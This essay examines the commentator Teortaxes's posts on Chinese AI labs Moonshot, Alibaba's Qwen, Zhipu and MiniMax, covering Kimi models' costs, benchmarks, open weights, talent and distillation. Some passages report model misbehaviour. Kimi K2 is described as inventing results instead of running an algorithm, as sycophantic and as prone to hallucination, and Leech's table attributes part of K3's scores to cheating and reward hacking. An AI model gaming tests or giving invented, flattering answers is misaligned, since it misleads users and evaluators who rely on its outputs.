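# Teortaxes on Chinese AI labs beyond DeepSeek: Kimi, Qwen, GLM and MiniMax

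## Teortaxes and the labs the account discusses

Teortaxes is the pseudonym of an AI commentator who posts on X as @teortaxesTex. The account is known for closely following DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab whose V3 and R1 models surprised the AI industry in early 2025. The essayist Gwern Branwen links to the account in the *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, a page of reading on the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, quotes the account often, including six posts in the round-up *Kimi K2* (2025).

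Teortaxes also writes about DeepSeek's competitors in China. These include Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; Alibaba, which makes Qwen; Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, which makes GLM; and MiniMax, whose models share its name. The account still uses DeepSeek as the standard of comparison. Within days of Kimi K2's release in July 2025, it was comparing K2 with a DeepSeek model from March.

### Tokens, weights and experts

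All these companies build large language models, which read and write text in tokens, often only parts of words. Users pay by the token. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, and in July 2026 a million output tokens cost $50 on Anthropic's Fable, $15 on Kimi K3 and $4.40 on GLM-5.2, according to Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. If a model has open weights, anyone can download those numbers and run the model under the developer's licence. These licences vary. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot has tightened its terms over time, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded in his notes on Chinese models. Kimi K2's licence added one condition, that very large commercial products display the name "Kimi K2". Kimi K3's licence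 is stricter for businesses that sell access to models. If they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, they must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

Most of the large models in question use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. An MoE model instead divides much of its network into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, whose outputs are then combined. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and their number largely determines the cost of running the model.

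Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion (about 3%) are active for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so K2 needs about 64 billion operations per token, compared with 2 trillion for a dense model of the same size. But the router may select any expert for the next token, so whoever runs K2 has to keep all 1 trillion parameters in memory.

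K2 is about 50% larger than DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total, and Moonshot deliberately gave it the same design. *fast-following the Moonshot* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum The Motte and a separate commentary on the same companies, reproduces a Moonshot employee's explanation. The team ran scaling experiments on variants of the architecture, found that none beat V3's design, and saw no point in being different for its own sake. K2's main technical novelty was its training method. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) that some people had expected to become unstable at that size. Moonshot reported no instability.

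After a model has learned from text, developers usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which they score its outputs and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek's version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. RL can teach a model to write a long chain of thought, or reasoning, before its answer, which makes the response more expensive. At K2's launch price of $2.50 per million output tokens, a 400-token answer cost a tenth of a cent. With 8,000 tokens of reasoning before it, the same answer would have cost about two cents.

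K2 had no long chain of thought at launch, and some users took this to mean it hadn't been trained with RL. Teortaxes corrected one of them, replying that "they obviously did RL", just without the long reasoning.

Four more terms come up in arguments about Chinese labs. Distillation is training one model on the outputs or judgements of another. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes suspected that Moonshot had done this with OpenAI's o3 because of some similar quirks, but this was only a hunch. Benchmaxxing is slang for tuning a model so that its test scores overstate its usefulness in practice. Fast following means reproducing a leader's advances soon after they appear. Autoresearch is using AI systems to do AI research.

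### The four developers

In the summer of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects (2025) ranked 19 Chinese labs by their contributions to open models rather than by raw ability. It placed DeepSeek and Qwen at the frontier, called Moonshot and Zhipu close competitors, and put MiniMax a step lower, in the same group as Tencent. Qwen, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have all replaced their main models since then.

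Unlike the other labs, Alibaba is an established internet company, and its Qwen team works inside its cloud division. The team releases models in many sizes, including small ones that suit academic labs and small businesses. Its current flagship is Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported in November that the company was keeping the weights closed. Willison noted that Alibaba had also withheld Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026, but then decided to release Qwen 3.8 Max in July. On 4 December, Alibaba published the weights of its newest model, a small one for local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The numbers in the name refer to the mixture-of-experts model's 35 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones.

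Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up led by Yang Zhilin, a graduate of Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon universities, and Alibaba is one of its lead investors. Moonshot kept its early K1 and K1.5 models closed. Its Kimi site lists the later models as K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and came out in July 2026. The latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) described it as a further-trained version of K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55 on its index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November, and on 3 December Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked it first among models with downloadable weights.

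Zhipu began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University and is now a listed company. In the summer of 2026 its market value at times passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion), on revenue of $106 million the year before. Then Kimi K3 came out and the shares fell 40% in two days, as Gordon reported. Zhipu's latest model, GLM-5.4, reached subscribers to its coding service on 23 November with vision and a million-token context window, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The company said it planned to release the weights, in an announcement carried by the business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, reported that management expected to launch GLM-5.5, a much larger model with about 3 trillion parameters, in December.

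MiniMax is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to 钛媒体 (TMTPost) in *天下苦闭源模型久矣，MiniMax要做多模态领域的Deepseek* (August 2026). Like Moonshot, it initially kept its models closed. It makes video, image and speech models as well as text models. MiniMax says its newest text model, M4, has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active, a smaller share than in K2. It designed M4 to run on several makes of chip, including Huawei's, because it could not get enough computing power from any one source. By MiniMax's own assessment, M4 matches any Chinese or open model on most tasks. Earlier, in October, the company released the weights of a smaller model with 428 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

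### How much of the account's opinion is on record

Teortaxes writes short posts, many of them replies in the middle of other people's conversations. A large share of them survive mainly as quotations. The Smol AI newsletter, which summarizes AI news and discussion, has a tag page for the account, *teortaxes tex*, but a tag shows only that the account was mentioned. Mowshowitz's quotations are far more useful because they preserve the wording, though they include only the posts Mowshowitz chose.

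The six quotations in the *Kimi K2* round-up vary widely in substance. One is only "Makes sense", posted below a user's comment that K2's answers read like Chinese fantasy novels in translation. It could be agreement or politeness, so it is too ambiguous to establish a position. Another, "It's overconfident", does name a fault, in answer to a complaint that K2 kept inventing results instead of running the algorithm.

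In a considered post about Moonshot's size, Teortaxes put the company at 200 people, few of them with experience at a leading lab. Teortaxes wrote that dozens of Western businesses could in theory have built K2 but none had, then added, "Not sure what it's telling tho."

The account also predicted that within days users would report "many stubborn shortfalls" in K2, and that DeepSeek's March version of V3 would turn out better for many purposes. When Mowshowitz checked, he had not yet seen such reports, although outside benchmarks did show weaknesses.

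The reply about RL is harder to classify because it reads like an offhand remark but makes a technical claim. Teortaxes says Moonshot "obviously" used RL and "maybe" used some improved GRPO. In the same reply, Teortaxes professes to be tired of a meme about an MoE made "from 4 finetuned experts", apparently the mistaken idea that such a model is a few separately trained models joined together. Quoting that phrase out of context would wrongly attribute the idea to Teortaxes.

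The amount of quoted comment on each lab is a poor measure of how much Teortaxes thought about it. Mowshowitz was collecting reactions to one launch, was particularly interested in K2's cost and prose, and was wary of any claim that a Chinese lab had "caught up". A post about GLM or MiniMax from the same week had no obvious place in that article, however carefully Teortaxes had argued it. The quotations also don't show whether Teortaxes changed position a month later.

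The posts also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz cites Teortaxes for the report that K2 could run at 185 tokens a second on Groq, a company that serves models on its own fast chips, but adds that the speed had since gone up. The account's forecast about K2's shortfalls, made a year before K3, ended with "They'll improve". Its July 2025 posts about Moonshot are evidence about K2 and the account's foresight, but they don't show what it thinks of K3.1 Pro.

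## What Teortaxes says about Kimi, Qwen, GLM and MiniMax

The account's posts about Kimi K2 contain specific claims that other people can test. There is much less material on the other three labs.

### K2's cost per task

In July 2025, Teortaxes called K2 "probably the cheapest model by far right now" for a wide range of tasks, meaning the total cost of a task rather than the price per token. K2 was cheap to begin with, had no long chain of thought and, as Teortaxes put it, "does not yap". Teortaxes likened it to Anthropic's best models, but said it was cheaper and more to the point.

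At K2's launch price, a 1,000-token answer cost $0.0025. If another model used 8,000 tokens at the same price, its answer would have cost $0.02. Its price would have had to be about 31 cents per million tokens to match the cost of K2's answer.

That sum leaves out the cost of input. Mowshowitz gives K2's launch price for fresh input as $0.60 per million tokens. Reading 20,000 tokens of code would add $0.012 to both bills, bringing them to $0.0145 and $0.032. K2 is still cheaper, but by a factor of about two instead of eight. So the claim is strongest for short questions and weaker for coding agents, which read far more than they write.

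A cheap answer is only useful if it is right. If a program can check the answer, the user can try again. In the output-only example, K2 could take eight attempts before it cost as much as one attempt by the reasoning model. But retrying only helps if K2 sometimes succeeds. Echo Nolan, one of the users Mowshowitz quotes, tried it on a problem that depended on understanding the mathematics in a paper. K2 failed, and its replies still didn't acknowledge the error when Nolan tried to steer it.

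K2 also wasn't the best deal on at least one kind of task. Håvard Ihle's WeirdML benchmark asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code. K2 did well for an open model without reasoning, but xAI's grok-3-mini, set to reason at length, scored higher and cost less. Teortaxes had said "probably" and "a wide range of tasks", so one counterexample doesn't refute the claim, but it makes "by far" look too strong.

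The claim doesn't hold for later Kimi models. At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, the same 1,000-token answer costs $0.015, six times as much as on K2, and K3 normally reasons before answering. K3.1 Pro is cheaper, at $10 per million, according to Willison (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost $0.87 in July 2026.

K3 was still cheaper per task than some American models. AINews (2026), the Smol AI newsletter, reported that Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task in its test suite of $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. K3's saving over the OpenAI model was about 10%, which is too small to make it "cheapest by far".

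### Whether Moonshot used reinforcement learning

Renji, the user whom Teortaxes corrected about RL, conceded the point, and Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence* (2025), confirms that Teortaxes was right. After K2 learned from text, Moonshot put it through a "joint reinforcement learning (RL) stage", in which the model improved by interacting with real and synthetic environments. According to a summary of the report on a discussion page started by the AI writer swyx, Moonshot based rewards on automatic checks where a program could verify the answer, for example by running a test on code, and on K2's own judgments against a written rubric where it couldn't. Moonshot also generated tens of thousands of examples of tool use to train K2.

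A developer can reward short answers or well-chosen actions as well as long reasoning, and K2's scores are consistent with this. It solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, but scored only 49.5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition where long reasoning usually helps a lot.

The fact that Moonshot used RL doesn't confirm the account's further guess, that the method was an improved GRPO.

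### Overconfidence

Teortaxes called K2 overconfident in response to a complaint from a user named Hannes, who had given the model a geometry problem about packing unit squares. Hannes also found K2 extremely sycophantic.

A model that knows little can still be reliable if it admits when it doesn't know. The complaint against K2 was that it answered anyway, and others noticed the same thing. Lech Mazur, who runs a set of language-model tests, found that K2 did badly on hallucinations, meaning invented facts. Tim Duffy saw K2 claim, in a conversation with Claude, that a Chinese student had asked it to justify the Tiananmen Square crackdown. One of Mowshowitz's readers got the answer that North Dakota borders Nebraska, which it doesn't.

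Users disagreed about how K2 responded to correction. Nolan found it stubborn, but another user, Leo Abstract, said it "humbly admitted fault" after failing a private test. Teortaxes's two-word verdict fits K2's inventions better than its response to correction.

A year later, K3 had a similar problem, which Artificial Analysis measured with its Omniscience test. The test lets a model decline to answer, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor K2.6, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

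Out of every 100 questions, K2.6 got 33 right and about 26 wrong, and declined the other 41. K3 got 46 right and about 28 wrong, and declined 26. So K3 gave considerably more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones, but when it didn't answer correctly, it was much more likely than K2.6 to give a wrong answer instead of declining. The comparison doesn't include K2, so it can't confirm what Teortaxes said about that model, but it does suggest that Moonshot hadn't fixed the fault.

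### The predicted disenchantment

Teortaxes expected users' enthusiasm for K2 to give way to "a certain disenchantment" because Moonshot lacked experience with models at this level.

Mowshowitz hadn't yet seen the predicted reports, but K2's weaknesses on outside benchmarks went beyond hallucinations. It did badly on Mazur's tests of finding the theme behind a set of examples and of grouping related words, and it did worst in an elimination game that tests social skills. Dominik Lukes was impressed by K2 overall but thought it was a generation behind on some multilingual and long-context tasks.

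K2 drew complaints, several of them in Mowshowitz's own article, but far more praise. It came first in Mazur's short-story test and on EQ-Bench 3, a benchmark of emotional intelligence. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models, reported that Moonshot had overtaken xAI in tokens processed within days of the launch, though Mowshowitz warned that OpenRouter's customers are a narrow slice of the market. There was still no sign of disenchantment on 17 July, when K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

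The evidence also gives little support to the forecast about 0324, DeepSeek's V3 update of March 2025. In Mowshowitz's summary of opinion, K2 was at least competitive with DeepSeek's V3, and many users thought it clearly better. But Teortaxes had said only that 0324 would win for "many usecases", without naming any. A model can be worse on average and still be better at many particular things, so it's hard to see what result would have proved the forecast wrong.

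### Later Kimi models

Mowshowitz's article also contains the sentence "Kimi will keep releasing strong models too." It comes directly after Teortaxes's post about the size of Moonshot's team and a remark on DeepSeek's prospects, and just before Mowshowitz's own commentary. It reads like the end of Teortaxes's post, but Mowshowitz could have written it, and only the original post would show which of them did.

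That was right, as Moonshot released five more notable models in the next 15 months. K2 Thinking arrived on 6 November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). It was the same size as K2 but reasoned at length and used tools as it went. Moonshot AI said it could make up to 200 or 300 tool calls in a row without human help (*Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*). On WeirdML, where K2's lack of reasoning had held it back, K2 Thinking scored 42.1%, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.1.

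K2.5 followed in January 2026. It kept K2's size and was the first of the line to take images and video as native input, according to Latent Space's *Moonshot Kimi K2.5* (2026). It could also manage up to 100 agents working in parallel. K2.6, which AllThings.How (2026) described as aimed at long coding jobs, came out in April.

K3, in July, was a much bigger change. It has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026), and its active and total parameter counts are both about three times K2's. Arena voters ranked K3 first for websites and other front-end code, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, but ninth for text. Moonshot admitted a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Mowshowitz expected it to be the strongest open model once the weights were out, but put it at least four months behind the best closed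 models, and more likely six. Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot released the weights in July, as promised. K3.1 Pro, the October update, later led the models with downloadable weights.

The prediction wasn't especially daring, since Mowshowitz had told readers in July 2025 to assume a reasoning version of K2 was coming. The scale of K3 was harder to foresee, and the sentence about "strong models" gives no indication of it.

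Teortaxes posted about K3 when it came out, though AINews paraphrases the posts instead of quoting them. Teortaxes was struck that Moonshot had more than doubled the size of its models while combining three new design features. The first, Kimi Delta Attention, changes how the model draws on earlier text, and Moonshot says it makes generating text up to 6.3 times faster with a million-token context. The second, Attention Residuals, changes how information passes between the model's layers. Moonshot says it makes training about 25% more efficient with less than 2% overhead. The third, LatentMoE, is a version of the mixture-of-experts design that uses 16 of 896 experts for each token.

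AINews also credits Teortaxes and another user with pointing out that open weights aren't necessarily cheap to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together to run K3 efficiently. The download is 1.56 terabytes, so it would take 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. A year earlier, Teortaxes was delighted by how cheap K2 was, and the very different emphasis now reflects differences between the models as much as any change of mind.

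The newsletter also links Teortaxes and another user to speculation about Anthropic's profit margins, a geopolitical turning point and near-term superintelligence. It doesn't show which of them said what, so none of these views can safely be attributed to Teortaxes.

### Qwen, GLM and MiniMax

The record includes a comment from Teortaxes on Qwen's openness but none on its quality. In July 2026, Alibaba updated its preview of Qwen 3.8 Max and said it looked forward to releasing a more capable official version and open-weighting it "for everyone". According to Latent Space's *not much happened today* (2026), Teortaxes immediately noticed the wording because it implied that Alibaba would open-weight the finished model and not just the preview.

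That reading was correct. Alibaba presented the finished model on 2 August and released its weights within a week, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It was the first of Alibaba's top-tier Max models that anyone could download, although the open version handled only text. Teortaxes had spotted a commitment in a company announcement. This shows that the account follows Qwen closely, but not how good it thinks the models are.

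No quoted verdict by Teortaxes on GLM or MiniMax has surfaced.

### Ranking the labs

Teortaxes therefore has no known ranking of the four labs. In July 2025, he compared Moonshot with DeepSeek and put DeepSeek ahead on experience and on usefulness for many tasks. If Teortaxes also wrote the doubtful lines in Mowshowitz's article, they hint at a ranking by originality. In those lines, DeepSeek is credited with having "redefined the LLM landscape" and is expected to do so again with V4, while Kimi is credited only with "strong models".

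In August 2025, Interconnects ranked all these companies by their open releases. It put Qwen in the top group, partly because Qwen releases models in many sizes. The companies rank differently on the test scores below, which come from Artificial Analysis's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (January 2026).

| Lab | Interconnects, August 2025 (open releases) | Artificial Analysis, January 2026 (test scores) |
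|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Frontier | 42 (V3.2) |
| Alibaba | Frontier | 40 (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) |
| Moonshot | Close competitor | 47 (Kimi K2.5) |
| Zhipu | Close competitor | 42 (GLM-4.7) |
| MiniMax | A step lower | 40 (MiniMax-M2.1) |

Alibaba drops from the top group to joint last, with a model that wouldn't have counted towards the Interconnects ranking because its weights were closed. Moonshot moves ahead of DeepSeek. This shows how quickly the order of the two labs could change, though it doesn't mean Teortaxes was wrong in July 2025, when the comparison was between K2 and 0324.

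According to Fortune, the lead among Chinese developers changed repeatedly in 2026, passing from DeepSeek with V4 in April to Zhipu with GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot with K3 in July. Alibaba's standing on openness also became less secure. Junyang Lin, who had been central to releasing Qwen's open models, resigned in March, and Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, worried that Qwen 3.5 might be the team's swan song. Qwen 3.8 Max eased that worry in August, but Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. Teortaxes's paraphrased comments on K3 don't include a new comparison with DeepSeek, so it's unclear whether the account still puts DeepSeek first.

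## Teortaxes on Chinese talent, engineering culture and open weights

### The K2 puzzle

In the post that put Moonshot at 200 people, Teortaxes also said that few of the staff had "frontier experience", that the GPU budget was modest, and that dozens of Western businesses could have made K2 but none did. Teortaxes found this "telling" but wasn't sure what it showed, so only these claims can be tested.

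*fast-following the Moonshot* supports the headcount. It gives the same figure, and the employee whose account it reproduces refers to "our tiny team". The premise about experience is less clear-cut. Yang Zhilin had worked at Google Brain and Meta before founding Moonshot, so he knew how big American labs operated. But many of the people building Chinese models are very young. Interconnected's *ChinAI mood* (2026), one of several reports from a group visit to the labs that spring, describes interns in their mid-20s who work as full staff for a year or two. Most of them come from Chinese universities and have never studied abroad. The visit took place a year after K2 and covered several labs, but the report fits what Teortaxes said.

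K2's final training run probably didn't cost much. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so its 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run needed about 2 million chip-hours and cost about $4 million. This leaves out salaries, data, experiments and failed attempts. Mowshowitz objected to a similar figure for DeepSeek V3 because people were comparing the cost of one training run with American labs' entire budgets.

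Moonshot's budget was modest only by the standards of companies like OpenAI and Google. In late 2024 it was spending about ¥200 million ($28 million) a month on advertising and buying users, according to the Motte essay. That monthly spending was about seven times the cost of K2's final training run.

The number of Western firms that could have made K2 may be well below "many dozens". The best reason to think that many could have is that DeepSeek had already published the design, which K2 follows so closely that its configuration files give the same model type. But Moonshot still needed stable training at that size, good data and a lot of careful engineering. Meta had far more money and, according to the essay, also based Llama 4 Maverick on V3, yet the model was a disappointment.

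The claim that none did was fair at the time. A comment below the essay put the best American open models, from Google and Nvidia, at 28th and 34th on the Arena leaderboard when K2 reached fifth place.

Mowshowitz replied that Americans mainly lacked a reason to build such a model. A Chinese team that trains a cheap model and releases it wins national prestige, and everyone around it, including the government, encourages it. An American team with the same ability can get a higher valuation by doing something else. The profit margin on an open model is usually zero, a top lab can overtake it at any time, and engineers good enough to build it will get better offers. Mowshowitz also thought restrictions breed creativity, and American teams had no need to economize on compute. These reasons explain why capable people wouldn't try to build such a model, but they don't account for Meta, which did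 try.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, adds a reason unrelated to prestige, the shortage of chips. US export controls have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022, so a lab may have a popular model and too little hardware to serve it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Chan argues that publishing the weights lets cloud companies run the model on machines they have already paid for. An American lab with plenty of chips would mostly lose sales by doing this. Moonshot loses some too, though K3's licence requires the larger hosts to negotiate with it first. Chan thinks the shortage makes opening the weights more attractive to Chinese labs but doesn't fully explain why they do it.

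### Whether "none did" still holds

If Mowshowitz is right about incentives, American open models should appear when companies have a commercial reason to make them. That is roughly what happened. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models because it expects them to increase demand for its chips. In July 2026 the US start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*. That is almost exactly K2's size. Amazon, which rents out computing power, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December.

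So Western companies have now made open models on K2's scale, though the first of these examples came a year later. Inkling is a better counterexample than Ergo, because Amazon, which made Ergo, is not a small company with a modest budget.

The best American open model, Ergo, is still behind the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo is about six months behind the closed models and Kimi about three. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the release of an open model's weights a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an Artificial Analysis index. Kimi scored 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. No better open model came out in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days. Ergo scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days before Ergo's release.

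The gap looks different in points, with Ergo only 14 behind Kimi but Kimi 31 behind the leader, Fable 5.2, at 368. Raschka's figures also show that the puzzle applies only to a particular period, because a year before K2 an American company was making open models that came close to the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in 2024, closer than DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) or Kimi K3 (95 days).

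How far behind the open models are also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.1 by two points on Artificial Analysis's main index. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* gives an average lag of three months on Epoch's own index. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, put the quality of K3's initial training about eight months behind. In cybersecurity tests that predate K3, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten the year before. All these estimates compare released models, and the American labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

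### Talent and autoresearch

K3 again raised the question of what Chinese labs have besides money. In July 2026 the researcher Gavin Leech guessed at the reasons for its "outsized benchmark gains", in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Source of the gains | Leech's guess |
|---|---|
| Benchmaxxing | 25% |
| "Usemaxxing" (tuning for popular uses) and shallow generalization | 20% |
| Cheating and reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task) | 20% |
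| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Underlying gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| Innovation that Western frontier models didn't already reflect | 10% |

Leech divided the distillation share into 3% for copying Claude's outputs, 5% for training on Moonshot's own synthetic data graded by frontier models, and 7% for rejection sampling, in which a lab generates many answers and keeps those that a frontier model rates as good.

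These figures are guesses, and they divide up only the part of K3's scores that seemed surprisingly high. Leech assigned 65% of that part to the top three rows, which would all make K3 look better in tests than it is in use. But K3's scores may not be very surprising. Mowshowitz pointed out that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters should be much better than its predecessor.

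Leech considered better autoresearch as another possible source but ruled it out because it "needs compute which they don't have". AI agents can suggest any number of training experiments, but each one takes chips to run. Teortaxes replied that autoresearch also scales with the "IQ and taste" of the human researchers, and added that "perhaps American frontier just has washed people", meaning people past their best. In a follow-up, Teortaxes denied arguing that American researchers have low IQs and said the objection was to "purely substitutive reasoning", which treats AI and compute as replacements for human judgement.

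The modest version of this argument is that talent multiplies compute. If half of one team's experiments are useful and only a quarter of another's are, the first team will learn as much from 1,000 chips as the second does from 2,000. A shortage of chips then makes autoresearch less productive but doesn't rule it out, so Leech's flat "no" goes too far. Leech had also counted Moonshot's efficient use of GPUs as a saving and not a gain in capability. Max Limelihood, another user in the exchange, argued that a lab can use the compute it saves for a larger model, and Mowshowitz agreed.

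But American labs have talented researchers too, and more chips. If talent multiplies compute, a lab with a tenth of a rival's chips needs ten times as many useful results from each chip to keep up. To explain a surprising gain at Moonshot, Teortaxes needs the much stronger claim that Chinese labs have better people or at least get more out of them. The "washed people" remark suggests this, but given the "perhaps" and the later denial, Teortaxes doesn't quite assert it.

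Mowshowitz had "considered and rejected" the hypothesis. He had no doubt that China has a lot of great talent and can innovate, especially in efficiency, but he didn't find it credible that Chinese researchers are better in general, particularly given their resources and experience. His reply addresses the strong claim but doesn't refute the more modest one.

An experiment could test whether talent multiplies compute by giving different researchers the same AI agents and the same number of chips, then comparing what they discover. The claim that Chinese labs have better people is harder to test. It would require comparing what labs achieve with equal compute after allowing for what they borrowed, or following researchers who move between Chinese and American labs. Moonshot says K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this only compares Moonshot's own models.

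Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, has informally compared the two countries' labs. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from February 2026, Lambert called the idea that Chinese labs are substantially more efficient "misleading". Lambert thought they were probably slightly more efficient out of necessity, but that their access to talent was "very similar". By July, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert was impressed that Moonshot could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources", and described K3 as good execution in known areas. The two views are compatible because using known methods costs less than discovering them, so a follower's small budget is weak evidence of superior talent.

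### Why the labs publish their weights

In the posts found so far, Teortaxes doesn't explain why Chinese labs publish their weights, but does seem to assume that the labs learn from one another. Teortaxes guessed that Moonshot had trained K2 with "another GRPO++", which implies that improved versions of DeepSeek's method were already in circulation.

The Moonshot employee quoted in *fast-following the Moonshot* gives three reasons for opening K2. The first is reputation, since a closed K2 would have attracted a small fraction of the attention. The second is outside help, as within 24 hours other people had adapted K2 to run on Apple's software and produced a compressed version, which the team had no time to do. The third is that open weights force a lab to make a better model. A company that sells a closed service can hide weaknesses by routing requests among ten models, but if it publishes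 the weights, strangers will run the same file and expect the advertised scores.

That last point is a good argument against hidden tricks but not against benchmaxxing, because a model tuned to do well on a test will do just as well when someone else downloads it and runs the same test.

DeepSeek's example also influenced other labs. The employee says its success proved that "power under the hood is the best marketing", and that the only regret was that Moonshot hadn't got there first. Moonshot abandoned its K1 line and put everything into K2. According to the essay, MiniMax's chief executive also committed to releasing models in DeepSeek's style, while Qwen, Zhipu and several others adopted DeepSeek's architecture and methods. Published methods save newcomers a lot of time. Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese labs started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's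 breakthrough and took about six months to get close to the best open models.

Lambert visited Moonshot, Zhipu, Qwen and other labs in spring 2026. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* describes their attitude to openness as practical. The labs want feedback on their models and want to support other developers, but Lambert didn't find them committed to releasing everything. Companies such as Meituan can keep specially tuned versions for their own products.

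That caution was justified, as Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dean Ball of OpenAI had suggested that Chinese companies open their weights partly because they are behind and few people would pay for a second-best Chinese model. If so, they would be expected to close their models as they catch up. Alibaba's decision fits this, but Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro even though that model was closer to the frontier than K3 had been.

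Lambert's account also offers an explanation of the K2 puzzle that doesn't depend on money or superior intelligence. Building a good model takes a lot of unglamorous work, and some brilliant people have to accept that their ideas won't be used. Lambert found less ego in the Chinese labs, where many of the core contributors are students who arrive without fixed ideas about what should work. Lambert had heard rumours that office politics brought down Meta's Llama team, which, if true, would help explain why Meta didn't produce a K2 despite its money. The Chinese labs' strengths are in solving problems that someone else has already shown to be solvable. Some of the technical leaders Lambert met doubted that China would soon develop a more inventive research culture, because that would require redesigning its education system and incentives.

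Lambert also thought the labs felt more like an ecosystem than "battling tribes", and that they greatly respected DeepSeek's research taste. A reader who said they worked at one of the labs disagreed, writing that tribalism was real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Another member of the group similarly warned in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the people they met were doing their best to make a good impression.

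### The distillation dispute

American companies object that some of this learning came from their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The company said it had traced Moonshot's accounts partly by matching them to the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

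Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls, so it benefits if people conclude that they depend on American models. It published its totals and described its methods, but did not release the underlying records. Many people also called the complaint hypocritical, since American labs had trained their own models on other people's writing (Latent Space, *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of >16 million "industrial-scale distillation attacks"*).

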